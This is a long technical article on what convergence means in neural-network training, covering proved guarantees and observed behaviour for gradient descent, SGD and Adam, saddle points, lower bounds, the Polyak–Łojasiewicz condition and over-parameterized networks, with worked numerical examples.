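# Convergence in neural-network training: what is proved, what is observed, and how a run is judged finished

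## What training does and what can converge

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training searches for weights that make the network's errors small on a set of examples. A formula scores how far each output is from the desired one, and the average score over the training data is the loss, f. The lowest possible loss is f*. The usual training methods use the gradient of f, a vector whose entries give the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. The gradient points toward higher loss, so a small enough step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. At a stationary point, the gradient is zero and gives no direction for a step.

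Researchers commonly call a run converged once the curve of loss against time goes flat, but in large networks this can happen without the weights reaching a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, trained ResNet-101, an image classifier with 101 layers, on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Within each stage of the run, the loss levelled off while the gradient norm (the length of the gradient vector) stayed roughly constant. The same happened with Transformer-XL, a language model, but on CIFAR-10, a smaller image task, the gradient did vanish. In some runs the norm even grows. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) reports this for ImageNet, and Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End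 of Training*, reports it for the last part of a language-model run. In such cases, the meaning of "converged" depends on which quantity one expects to settle.

### The training step

Gradient descent repeats the update w ← w − η∇f(w), where w is the vector of all the weights, ∇f(w) is the gradient, and the learning rate η sets the step size. Weissmann's lecture notes *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) show that among all directions of equal length, the negative gradient gives the fastest initial decrease in f. Progress is slow if η is too small, and the weights may diverge if it is too large.

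Computing the exact gradient requires a pass over the whole training set, which is slow. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a batch, a random sample of examples, often a few hundred. The estimate equals the full-batch gradient on average but varies around it with variance σ², the gradient noise. An epoch is one pass through the training data. The ImageNet runs above took 90 epochs, whereas language models are often trained for only one.

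Practitioners add momentum and weight decay to this update. Momentum keeps a running velocity, so that successive steps in the same direction build up. Weight decay pulls every weight a little towards zero at each step. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) write the combination as v ← βv − g − λw, then w ← w + ηv, where g is the gradient, β is the momentum coefficient (typically 0.9) and λ is the strength of the decay.

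Adam is the most common method for training language models. It keeps a running average, m, of each weight's gradient and another, s, of the gradient's square, and moves the weight by η·m/√s. If every gradient in a run were half as large, m and √s would both halve and the step would stay the same. Small gradients alone therefore do not stop Adam. AdamW is the version that applies weight decay separately from this ratio.

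### Minima and saddles

A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. Such a loss is shaped like a bowl, possibly with a flat bottom, and all its stationary points are global minima. Neural-network losses are not convex, so they can have other stationary points. For example, the function 3x⁴ − 4x³ − 12x² has slope 12x(x + 1)(x − 2), which is zero at three points. It has a global minimum of −32 at x = 2, a local minimum of −5 at x = −1, and a local maximum at x = 0. Gradient descent with small steps ends at −1 if it starts just left of zero and at 2 if it starts just right of zero.

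With two or more variables, the loss can also have saddles, which are stationary points where it rises in some directions and falls in others, as x² − y² does at the origin. A saddle is strict if the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. Weissmann notes that, under suitable smoothness conditions, gradient descent with small constant steps and a random start avoids strict saddles with probability one, but this result doesn't limit how long the weights may stay near a strict saddle. Even if a run reaches a zero gradient, then, that is weak evidence of success.

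### Five senses of convergence

| What settles | Meaning |
|---|---|
| The weights | w approaches a single point |
| The gradient norm | The length of ∇f(w) approaches zero |
| The training loss | f(w) approaches some limit, not necessarily f* |
| The long-run distribution | The share of steps that the weights spend in each region approaches a fixed value, and so do time averages such as the mean loss |
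| Held-out performance | The loss or score on data kept out of training approaches a limit |

Convergence of the weights is the most demanding of these. If the weights approach a point, the training loss and the held-out loss approach their values at that point, because both are continuous functions of the weights. The long-run distribution also concentrates at that point. Accuracy could still keep changing if an example were exactly on the border between two classes, because accuracy counts right and wrong answers. The gradient also approaches its value at the limit, but that value is zero only under further conditions.

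Weissmann proves that if plain full-batch gradient descent converges to a limit, the gradient there is zero, provided the learning rates of all the steps add up to infinity, as they do for a constant η. If the gradient at the limit were not zero, every step late in the run would point in nearly the same direction, and the steps would carry the weights infinitely far, so the weights could not converge.

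The condition on the learning rates matters because weights can converge to a point that isn't stationary if the rates shrink too fast. Suppose we minimize f(w) = w²/2 from w = 1, with learning rates 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Each step multiplies w by one minus the learning rate, and the product of all these factors is exactly 1/2, so w converges to 1/2 even though the minimum is at 0. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues, 2022) keeps the learning rate fixed for simplicity, but notes that a rapidly vanishing rate can force the weights to stop at arbitrary points, whatever the loss there. If the weights stop moving at the end of a run with a decayed learning rate, that is therefore poor evidence that they have reached a stationary point.

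Weight decay can also make training converge where the gradient of the loss f is not zero. SGD with weight decay optimizes f(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖², and where the gradient of that sum is zero, the gradient of f is −λw. With AdamW, the gradient of f can be further from zero. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove that if full-batch AdamW converges, under mild conditions on its settings, it converges to a candidate solution of the problem of minimizing f while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. With λ = 0.1 and f(w) = (w − 30)²/2, the weight moves towards 30 but stops at the upper bound, w = 10, where the gradient of f is −20.

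Often there is no point where the weights can stop. SGD stays at a stationary point of f only if every batch gradient is zero there; otherwise a later step moves the weights away. Even without this noise, a network can lack suitable stationary points. Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale signals to a standard size, so the overall size of the preceding weights doesn't affect the output. Because scaling those weights leaves f unchanged, its gradient with respect to them is perpendicular to the weight vector. Weight decay pulls along that vector, so it cannot cancel the gradient. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) proves that the loss with weight decay therefore has no stationary point at which such weights are non-zero. By Weissmann's theorem, gradient descent at a constant learning rate can converge only to a stationary point, so it cannot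 bring these weights to rest at a non-zero value.

### What a small gradient leaves open

Standard theory for non-convex losses guarantees a point with gradient norm below some ε, but that point may still be far from any minimum. For example, f(w) = ln(1 + w²) has only one stationary point, the minimum at w = 0, where f* = 0. At w = 1000 the gradient is about 0.002 and the loss about 13.8. Gradient descent with η = 0.1 lowers the loss by roughly 0.0004 in a thousand steps and needs some 2.5 million steps to reach the minimum. The flat loss curve and tiny gradient could be mistaken for convergence to a minimum. The chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning* in the open textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* lists vanishing gradients, local minima and saddle points among the field's most vexing difficulties.

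The loss may not settle even when the gradient goes to zero. *Gradient Descent in the Absence of Global Lipschitz Continuity of the Gradients* (2022) constructs a function on which gradient descent drives the gradient to zero while the loss diverges. The construction needs a gradient that can change arbitrarily fast from place to place.

The weights may not converge even when the loss and the gradient do. The classic example is the "Mexican hat", a smooth surface with a groove that spirals out towards a circle. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) describes what happens there under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The loss and the gradient go to zero, but the weights follow the groove forever without converging to any one point on the circle. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) gives the same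 example for gradient descent with ordinary steps, along a path of infinite length.

This case probably matters little for neural networks. The Łojasiewicz condition limits how flat the surface can be near a stationary point. Under this condition, weights that stay bounded follow a path of finite length and therefore converge. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) notes that every analytic function satisfies the condition, and networks with smooth activations such as tanh normally have analytic losses. If a real network's weights keep moving, noise, large steps and weight decay are more likely causes than a spiral groove.

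### When the loss settles and the weights do not

In the textbook setting, a flat loss implies a small gradient, which is why the ImageNet measurements are a puzzle. Let L be the smoothness constant, a bound on how fast the gradient can change as w changes. One step of full-batch gradient descent then lowers the loss by at least η(1 − ηL/2)‖∇f(w)‖². If η is below 2/L, this amount is positive whenever the gradient is not zero. The loss cannot fall below f*, so the decreases must shrink to zero, and so must the gradient.

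The argument fails at η = 2/L. For f(w) = w²/2, where L = 1, each step with a learning rate of 2 changes w to −w, so the loss and the gradient norm stay constant.

Zhang and colleagues give a more complex example, full-batch gradient descent on 100·sin θ₁·sin θ₂, for which L = 100 and the threshold is 0.02. With η = 0.01, the two weights quickly settle at a stationary point. With η = 0.04, they end up cycling among a few points, and the loss and gradient norm rise and fall with them. The time averages of both converge, but the average gradient norm cannot converge to zero, because a weight vector with zero gradient would not move. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) reports a related pattern in real networks, whose full-batch losses rise and fall over short spans but decline over long ones.

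In the sine example, the long-run distribution settles. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, define it through the average fraction of steps that the weights spend in each region. Any limit of these fractions is invariant, meaning that weights drawn at random from it have the same distribution after one more training step. The expected loss is therefore the same before and after the step, even though almost every individual draw has moved. Expected loss can stay constant in this way at any gradient norm.

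The ordinary training curve is partly a time average. Zhang and colleagues plotted the ImageNet loss both in the usual way, as the mean of the batch losses during each epoch, and for the weights at the end of each epoch. The usual curve was much smoother, so some of the flatness that people read as convergence comes from the averaging.

Even time averages need not settle. For SGD with weight decay and a suitably bounded start, Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected change in loss per step, averaged over the first n steps, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But a loss could stay at 1 for ten steps, at 2 for the next hundred, at 1 for the next thousand, and so on. Its average change per step would go to zero, yet its running average would swing between about 1.1 and 1.9 forever. Zhang and colleagues cite a mathematical counterexample of this type and leave open whether gradient descent on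 networks can produce one. Their theorem also does not establish how low the loss is.

### Held-out performance

Training minimizes the average loss on the training examples, but the user cares about the expected loss on new ones. The training loss can keep falling while the held-out loss stays flat or rises, which is overfitting. The training loss can also stay flat while the weights and the model's predictions on new data keep changing.

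Held-out scores can also settle when the weights do not. Chandramoorthy and colleagues trained VGG16, another image classifier, on CIFAR-10 four times from different starting weights, with a constant learning rate of 0.01. The weights of the second layer followed four quite different paths, while test accuracy settled into the same range in every run. The researchers assume that the long-run average loss on any example does not depend on the starting weights, but four runs of one network are weak evidence for such a general claim.

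The function a network computes can keep changing after its score has stabilized. *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018) tracked how far a network's outputs moved during training with SGD, and found that they kept drifting long after the test error levelled off at around the fifteenth epoch. An error rate measures only how many answers are wrong, so it can stay the same while the network gets different ones wrong.

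## What is proved about SGD on smooth losses

Full-batch gradient descent with a small enough learning rate lowers the loss at every step until the gradient vanishes. An SGD step can raise the loss if the batch is unrepresentative. A weaker version of this result holds on average and gives the standard convergence guarantee for SGD on non-convex losses.

### The standard guarantee

The proof assumes that the smoothness constant L is finite, that the batch gradient g equals the full-batch gradient on average, and that the variance of g is at most σ² everywhere. Let Δ be the initial loss minus f*.

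Smoothness limits how far the loss after a step can exceed the straight-line prediction from the gradient:

f(w − ηg) ≤ f(w) − η∇f(w)·g + (Lη²/2)‖g‖²

Now average over the choice of batch. The product ∇f(w)·g becomes ‖∇f(w)‖², and ‖g‖² becomes ‖∇f(w)‖² plus at most σ². If η is at most 1/L, this gives

expected new loss ≤ f(w) − (η/2)‖∇f(w)‖² + Lη²σ²/2

The middle term is the progress from the gradient and the last is the damage from noise. Over T steps the loss cannot fall by more than Δ in total. Adding up the T inequalities and dividing by ηT/2 therefore gives

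expected average of ‖∇f‖² over the T steps ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + Lησ²

The first term approaches zero as the run gets longer. The second does not depend on T, so at a constant learning rate the bound never falls below Lησ². SGD itself can level off near this value. On the quadratic f(w) = Lw²/2 with gradient noise of constant variance σ², the mean squared gradient settles at Lησ²/(2 − ηL), which is between half of Lησ² and all of it.

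A larger η shrinks the first term and raises the second. The bound is lowest where the two are equal, at η = √(2Δ/(LTσ²)), and its value there is 2√(2ΔLσ²/T). To bring this down to ε², SGD needs T = 8ΔLσ²/ε⁴ steps.

Suppose Δ = 10, L = 100 and σ² = 1. For ε = 0.1, the formula gives 8 × 10⁷ steps at a learning rate of 0.00005. For ε = 0.01, it gives 8 × 10¹¹ steps at a learning rate of 0.0000005. These constants are invented, but the exponent does not depend on them, so reaching a gradient ten times smaller takes ten thousand times as many steps. By comparison, 90 epochs of ImageNet in batches of 256 take about 450,000 steps.

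Larger batches reduce the number of steps but not the amount of computation. If σ² = 1 is the variance for single examples, batches of 200 divide it by 200, and SGD reaches ε = 0.1 in 400,000 steps but still processes 8 × 10⁷ examples. Beyond that batch size, reducing the steps in proportion would require η > 1/L, so further increases save fewer steps.

With exact gradients σ² is zero, and η = 1/L gives 2LΔ/ε² steps, or 200,000 for ε = 0.1 and 20 million for ε = 0.01. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (2017) proves that no method using only gradients can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. But each step needs a pass over all the data, so with a million training examples, SGD has the lower bound on per-example gradient evaluations until ε falls to about 0.002.

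The assumption of bounded variance fails even for linear regression, where the batch gradients differ more and more as the weights move away from the solution (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*). The variance may also be infinite if extreme batch gradients are common enough. The expected squared gradient norm, which the standard result bounds, can then be infinite too. Liu (2026), in *In-Expectation Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Methods under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, proves that unmodified SGD still converges, though more slowly, when convergence is measured by the average of a lower power of the gradient norm. If the noise has a finite moment of order 1.5 but no finite variance, the number of steps grows roughly as ε⁻⁶ instead of ε⁻⁴.

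### Which weights the guarantee covers

The bound applies to an average over the whole run, so stopping at a step drawn uniformly at random gives weights whose expected squared gradient norm is at most ε². At least one step in the run has a squared gradient norm no larger than the run's average, but finding it would require full-batch gradients.

*Last-Iterate Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Unbounded Problems* (2026) notes that practitioners normally keep the last weights instead. It proves that for smooth convex losses the last weights converge too, at a rate of 1/√T if T is fixed in advance and (ln T)/√T if it is not.

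For non-convex losses no comparable guarantee exists. *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points with Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Drori and Shamir, 2019) shows this with an S-shaped function of one weight. The function equals −1/2 for weights below −1, rises smoothly, and equals 1/2 for weights above 1. Gradient descent that starts on either flat part never moves. The final position depends continuously on the start, so for every T some starting point leads to exactly 0 after T steps, where the slope is 1. The last gradient may therefore be large however long the run is. The average gradient over a long run is still small, because the weight spends only a limited number of steps on the steep part. The argument also rules out a guarantee for any fixed weighted average of the weights from different steps. When the gradients are noisy, the argument needs a loss with many dimensions, so that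 little of the noise falls along the direction that matters.

The proof does not show that SGD lowers the loss, either. With the best η, the noise terms over T steps add up to Δ, so in the worked example the loss could start 10 above f* and end 20 above it without violating the inequality. The proof also does not distinguish a minimum from a saddle or a maximum.

### Why the rate cannot be improved in general

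In *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019) prove that under the same three assumptions, every algorithm needs at least a constant times ΔLσ²/ε⁴ batch gradients in the worst case, so neither a better method nor a better proof can reduce ε⁻⁴. They credit the upper bound for SGD to Ghadimi and Lan.

Their hard case is a long chain of coordinates. At any point, the gradient reveals at most one new coordinate, and the gradient's norm stays above ε until the algorithm has found about LΔ/ε² coordinates. Noise hides the next coordinate, so each batch gradient reveals it with a probability of only about ε²/σ². Ignoring constants, the worked example with ε = 0.1 has 100,000 coordinates to find, and each takes about 100 batch gradients, for a total of 10 million.

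The noise in this construction falls entirely on the one coordinate that the algorithm needs next. There is no reason to expect noise in a real training set to do this, so the result limits what can be proved from the three assumptions, and training real networks may take far fewer gradients. If we also assume that gradients of the same batch at two nearby points are close on average, methods that compare such pairs need only about ε⁻³ gradients, which Arjevani and colleagues show is also optimal. For convex losses, the best methods need about ε⁻².

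Drori and Shamir prove that plain SGD with reasonable step sizes needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ steps to reach a gradient of size ε, even on convex quadratic functions with Gaussian noise and even if only the smallest gradient in the run counts. A quadratic with one steep and one shallow direction gives some idea why this happens with a constant learning rate η. If the steep direction has curvature 100 and gradient noise of variance 1, η must be about 0.0002 to keep the mean squared gradient in that direction near ε² = 0.01. If the shallow direction starts with a gradient of 0.2 and a loss of 10, its curvature is 0.002, and its gradient takes about 1.7 million steps to halve at this learning rate. Reducing ε tenfold to 0.01 and the starting gradient to 0.02, with the same starting loss, makes η and the shallow curvature each a hundred times smaller, so halving takes about 17 billion steps.

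### Saddles

A second-order stationary point is a stronger target than a small gradient because it must also have almost no downward curvature. The loss curves downwards along any eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, that has a negative eigenvalue. The usual definition requires a gradient norm of at most ε and no Hessian eigenvalue below −√(ρε), where ρ is a bound on how fast the Hessian can change. The saddle of x² − y² fails this test because its Hessian has an eigenvalue of −2.

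Gradient descent usually avoids such a saddle because any small displacement along the downward direction grows. On x² − y², each step multiplies x by 1 − 2η and y by 1 + 2η. The weights converge to the saddle only if y starts at exactly zero, which has probability zero for a random start. From y = 10⁻⁶ with η = 0.01, y grows to 1 in about 700 steps. Noise normally helps because it pushes y away from zero.

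Drori and Shamir describe a theorem by Fang and colleagues that gives a rate for this. SGD finds a second-order stationary point in about ε⁻³·⁵ steps, and the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of weights. This is faster than the standard guarantee, but it requires stricter conditions. The Hessian must change at a limited rate, and the noise must spread out over all directions. The output is an average of the weights from late steps, excluding those too far from the final weights.

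These arguments apply only to strict saddles. At a non-strict saddle, the loss decreases only through terms above second order, and gradient descent can converge to the saddle from many starting points. For f(x) = x³, gradient flow from any positive x converges to 0, although the loss is lower at negative x.

Deep networks have non-strict saddles too. For example, the loss ½(xyz − 1)², which fits the product of three weights to a target of 1, has zero gradient and zero Hessian at the origin. Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg prove in *Avoidance of Non-Strict Saddle Points by Blow-Up* (2026) that gradient flow from almost every starting point avoids a class of non-strict saddles that includes this one. They conjecture a more general version that would cover many more saddles of deep linear networks, in which every layer only multiplies its input by a matrix.

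Even when gradient descent avoids the origin, it can take a very long time to move away from it. If all three weights start at 0.001, gradient descent with η = 0.01 needs about 100,000 steps to leave, and for most of them the run looks converged. Starting ten times closer to the origin multiplies the number of steps by ten, whereas starting ten times closer to the saddle of x² − y² adds fewer than 120 steps.

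### Constructed cases in which SGD fails

The gradient noise in SGD can keep the weights at a saddle point instead of pushing them away. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives examples.

In one of these, each batch has the loss xw²/2, where x is 1 or −2 with equal probability. The average loss is −w²/4, which has a maximum at w = 0, so full-batch gradient descent moves away from zero. With η = 1, SGD multiplies w by 0 when x = 1 and by 3 when x = −2. The first time x = 1, w lands on the maximum and stays there. After 20 steps, the chance that w is still moving is below one in a million. By then, the expected value of w is more than 3,000 times its starting value, because the rare runs that escape go very far. A proof about averages could therefore be misread as showing that SGD escapes the maximum when nearly every run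 is stuck there.

The effect occurs even when no step lands exactly on zero. At η = 0.8 the two factors are 0.2 and 2.6. Their product is 0.52, so w shrinks over a typical pair of steps. In 2,000 simulated runs at this setting, Ziyin and colleagues found that the weights gathered at the maximum. When they added a term w⁴/4, which creates two minima, no run settled at either. Below η = 0.5 the product exceeds one and SGD escapes the maximum.

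A smaller learning rate does not always solve the problem. If x is 1 or −1.1, the maximum is shallower, and even at the best learning rate up to 1, w typically takes about 880 SGD steps to grow by a factor of e, compared with about 20 steps for full-batch gradient descent with η = 1. The escape time grows without bound as the two values of x get closer to cancelling.

A run stuck at a maximum still satisfies the standard guarantee. The theorems on escaping saddles do not apply, because they require bounded noise that persists at the saddle. Here the noise vanishes at the maximum and grows with distance from it, so it can bring distant weights back.

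Ziyin and colleagues also trained a network with one hidden neuron and two weights on a single input whose label was −1 or 2 at random. With η = 0.001, the weights ended in the valley of global minima, where the loss is 2.25. With η = 0.1, all 1,000 runs converged to the saddle where both weights are zero and the loss is 2.5. Training diverged when η was above about 0.11, and there was almost no sign of divergence just below that value.

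It is unknown whether this happens in large networks. Ziyin and colleagues call their examples simplistic and far from practice. They note that the Hessians of many large networks still have negative eigenvalues at the end of training. This would be equally consistent with a run held at a saddle and one that had not finished escaping.

### Learning rates that shrink to zero

At a constant learning rate, the bound does not shrink to zero, and it applies only to an average over the run. Almost-sure convergence removes both limits. With probability one, the gradient in a single run goes to zero, so the result also applies to the last weights. The classic conditions are that the learning rates sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. Rates proportional to 1/k at step k satisfy both.

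By the descent inequality, noise adds at most Lη²σ²/2 to the expected loss at each step, so its total contribution is finite if the squared learning rates have a finite sum. The sum of η‖∇f‖² over all steps must then also be finite. Because the learning rates sum to infinity, the gradient norm cannot stay above any fixed positive level forever. A longer argument shows that it cannot return to such a level infinitely often.

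The result gives no bound on how long convergence takes. With a learning rate of 0.01/k at step k, the learning rates over the first million steps add up to the same total as about 14 steps at a constant 0.01. On the S-shaped function of Drori and Shamir, the gradient also goes to zero from every start, but the time this takes has no upper limit. Weissmann's lecture notes explicitly set the stopping criterion aside as a practical matter and study what happens as the number of steps tends to infinity.

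Most such theorems also assume that the smoothness constant L is finite over the whole space, which is false even for simple networks. For a network of two weights in sequence with loss ½(w₂w₁ − 1)², the gradient changes faster and faster as the weights grow. A proof for such a network has to show separately that the weights stay bounded.

In *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks* (October 2026), Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues prove a convergence result for deep linear networks trained on squared loss plus a penalty λ(½‖w‖²)^β, where β is at least the number of layers. When the weights are large, the penalty outweighs the rest of the loss and pulls them back. Once the weights are known to be bounded, the SGD path follows gradient flow more and more closely as the learning rate shrinks. Gradient flow lowers the penalized loss except at stationary points,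 so SGD can accumulate only at those points. With probability one, the penalized loss converges, and both its gradient and the distance from the weights to the set of stationary points go to zero. The theorem does not guarantee that the weights approach a minimum or settle at a single point.

The penalty is much stronger than the one in common use. Ordinary weight decay corresponds to β = 1, but for a three-layer network the theorem requires β of at least 3, a penalty that grows with the sixth power of the weights' length. The case without any penalty remains open. The theorem also permits only tiny learning rates, with a first rate of about 0.00003 in one of the three-layer experiments. Runs that violated these conditions, with a first rate of 0.9 and a weaker penalty, also stayed bounded, so the conditions are far from necessary.

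### Adam

The guarantees above do not apply to Adam, which keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average s of the squared gradient, and takes steps proportional to m/√s. At each step, Adam keeps a fraction β₁ of the old m and a fraction β₂ of the old s. The default values of β₁ and β₂ are 0.9 and 0.999, and developers of large language models often use 0.9 and 0.95.

*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) gives a convex problem on which Adam moves away from the minimum. The problem has a single weight, which must stay between −1 and 1. The loss has slope n on one batch in every n and slope −1 on the others, so the average slope is 1/n and the minimum is at −1. If n = 3 and β₂ is small, s is close to the square of the latest gradient, and Adam divides the slope of 3 by about 3 and the slopes of −1 by about 1. In every three batches it therefore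 takes roughly one step to the left and two to the right, and it ends at 1, the worst point. Neither shrinking the learning rate in proportion to 1/√k nor drawing the batches at random fixes this.

For any β₁ below √β₂, there is an n large enough to cause this failure, and the usual settings all lie in that range. Zhang and colleagues observe that the problem in the counterexample is chosen after β₁ and β₂ are fixed, while practitioners tune them to a given problem. For a fixed number of batches, they prove that Adam converges if β₂ is close enough to 1, because s then changes slowly and Adam divides large and small gradients by nearly the same number. They also prove that with small β₁ and β₂ the weights, the gradient and the loss can all diverge to infinity, even when the average loss is a simple bowl.

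The theorem does not cover the settings people use, because it requires 1 − β₂ to be at most of the order of 1/n⁵, where n is the number of batches in the training set. For 100 batches, that is 10⁻¹⁰ times an unspecified constant, whereas the default value of 1 − β₂ is 10⁻³. Zhang and colleagues do not regard the threshold as tight. When they tried 2,500 combinations of β₁ and β₂ on two small image tasks, large values of β₂ worked well almost regardless of β₁. The theorem also implies that smaller batches need a larger β₂, which matches practice. In results they reproduce for a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, the best β₂ was 0.999 for batches of 64 and 0.95 for batches of 2,048 or more.

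Even with a suitable β₂ and a shrinking learning rate, Adam reaches an exact stationary point only if the batch gradients all vanish there. Otherwise the theorem guarantees only convergence to a neighbourhood of the stationary points, which gets smaller as β₂ approaches 1. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues on a convex quadratic function, the gradient likewise did not go to zero. The cause is a milder form of the effect in the counterexample. Adam discounts unusually large gradients, so its average step can be zero at a point where the average gradient is not.

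Reddi, Kale and Kumar proposed a variant, AMSGrad, which never lets the divisor decrease. It solves their convex problem, but Ziyin and colleagues prove that AMSGrad can still converge to a local maximum on a non-convex loss like the one above. In their simulations, AMSGrad converged to the maximum with and without momentum. Adam with momentum avoided the maximum but did not reach the minimum.

Other convergence proofs for the unmodified method also have limitations. Some rule out divergence by assuming that gradients are bounded. Some need β₁ and β₂ to depend on the planned length of the run. Others give a bound proportional to 1/ϵ, where ϵ is a small constant that Adam adds to the divisor. Its default value is 10⁻⁸, which makes the bound too large to be useful. For losses with kinks, *Adam Converges in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Liu, 2026) gives the first convergence rate for the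 classical form of Adam, using a randomly scaled learning rate. The bound shrinks as 1/T^(2/13), where T is the number of steps, so reducing it tenfold takes about three million times as many steps.

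## Networks large enough to fit all their training data

The rates for SGD on non-convex losses are slow because the proofs assume little beyond smoothness. Much stronger results hold under interpolation, where some setting of the weights fits every training example. In the best case, the loss, the gradient and the weights all converge quickly.

Fitting n examples with one output each means solving n equations for the weights. If there are more weights than equations, solutions usually exist and form continuous curves or surfaces. For example, the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² is zero along the whole curve w₁w₂ = 1. Such a loss is not convex even close to a solution. The loss is zero at (2, ½) and (½, 2) but about 0.16 halfway between them. It is also positive halfway between any two points on that branch of the curve, however close they are. *Fit without fear* (2021) concludes that convexity cannot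 be the basis for analysing such networks and instead uses the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which allows curved sets of minima.

### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

A loss satisfies the PL condition if there is a constant μ > 0 such that, for all w,

½‖∇f(w)‖² ≥ μ(f(w) − f*)

The gradient can then be small only where the loss is close to f*, so every stationary point is a global minimum. For example, x² + 3 sin²x is not convex but satisfies the condition with μ = 1/32 (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2016, *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*).

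Their convergence proof takes a few lines. With η = 1/L, each step of full-batch gradient descent lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f(w)‖²/(2L). By the PL condition, this is at least (μ/L)(f(w) − f*), so every step removes at least a fraction μ/L of the remaining gap. If the gap is Δ at the start, then after k steps

f(w) − f* ≤ (1 − μ/L)ᵏ Δ

The gradient shrinks at a geometric rate too. No step can take the loss below f*, so ‖∇f(w)‖² is at most 2L(f(w) − f*). Each step has length η times the gradient norm, so the total length of the steps is finite and the weights converge to a single point.

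With Δ = 10, L = 100 and μ = 0.1, gradient descent needs at most about 12,200 steps to bring the gradient norm down to 0.1, and 16,800 to bring it down to 0.01. If we assume only smoothness, the bounds rise to 200,000 and 20 million steps.

Neural networks do not satisfy the condition everywhere. For example, the two-weight loss above has a saddle at the origin, where the gradient is zero but the loss is ½. *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) proves that the condition only needs to hold in a ball around the starting weights, with a radius proportional to 1/μ. The ball then contains weights that fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent with a small enough η converges to such weights without leaving the ball.

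### Why very wide networks satisfy it

Let rᵢ be the network's error on example i, and gᵢ the gradient of its output on that example with respect to the weights. The squared loss ½Σrᵢ² has gradient Σrᵢgᵢ, whose squared length is rᵀKr, where K is the tangent kernel, the n × n matrix of dot products gᵢ·gⱼ. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K, then rᵀKr is at least λ‖r‖², which is 2λ times the loss. The PL condition therefore holds with μ = λ wherever λ is positive.

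A positive λ means the vectors gᵢ are linearly independent, so the contributions of different examples to the gradient cannot cancel while any error remains. Linear independence requires at least as many weights as equations. In the two-weight example, K is the single number w₁² + w₂², which is zero only at the saddle.

It remains to show that λ stays positive during training. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) proves that as the layers of a network become infinitely wide, its training follows a fixed kernel that depends only on the architecture and the scale of the random starting weights. Liu, Zhu and Belkin extend the argument to finite widths. The distance from the starting weights to a perfect fit does not grow with the width, so in a wide network each weight needs to move only a little, and the vectors gᵢ hardly change. Within a ball of fixed radius around the starting weights, the change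 in K shrinks as one over the square root of the width. If λ is positive at the start, as it normally is when no two training inputs coincide, it stays positive throughout the ball when the network is wide enough.

However, the width this theorem requires for a network with three hidden layers grows as 1/μ²⁰ when μ is small, so halving μ multiplies that width by about a million.

### Why gradient noise fades

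Losses such as squared error are never negative. If their average is zero, each example's loss is zero and therefore at its minimum, so each example's gradient is also zero. Every batch gradient is then zero at a perfect fit, and SGD can settle there without learning-rate decay.

Suppose two examples have the losses ½(w − 1)² and (3/2)(w − 1)². An SGD step with learning rate η multiplies w − 1 by 1 − η on the first example and by 1 − 3η on the second, so w converges to 1 at any η below 2/3. If the losses are instead ½w² and ½(w − 2)², their average is again lowest at w = 1, but the two gradients there are 1 and −1, so SGD at a constant learning rate never converges.

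The noise also fades early enough to preserve the geometric rate. If the gradient of each example's loss has smoothness constant β, its squared length is at most 2β times that loss. The expected squared length of a batch gradient is therefore at most 2βf(w). Putting this and the PL condition into the one-step inequality for SGD, with f* = 0, gives

expected new loss ≤ (1 − 2ημ + Lβη²) f(w)

With η = μ/(Lβ), the factor is 1 − μ²/(Lβ). For μ = 0.1 and L = β = 100, it takes a million steps to reduce the loss by a factor of e under this bound, compared with a thousand for full-batch gradient descent. Liu and colleagues prove a local version, in which SGD converges geometrically with high probability if the condition holds in a large enough ball.

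Karimi and colleagues show that when noise persists, even under the PL condition, SGD with a constant learning rate η approaches f* geometrically only until the gap is proportional to η. With a suitably decaying rate, SGD can reach f*, but the gap shrinks only as 1/k.

### How wide the networks have to be

Most explicit width requirements are for networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. In *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, Zou and Gu (2019) call the earlier requirements, including one that grows as n²⁴, unrealistic. They reduce the exponent to 8 for full-batch gradient descent and 17 for SGD. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) requires width to grow as n⁴ for residual networks, whose layers have shortcut connections around them, but assumes smooth activations.

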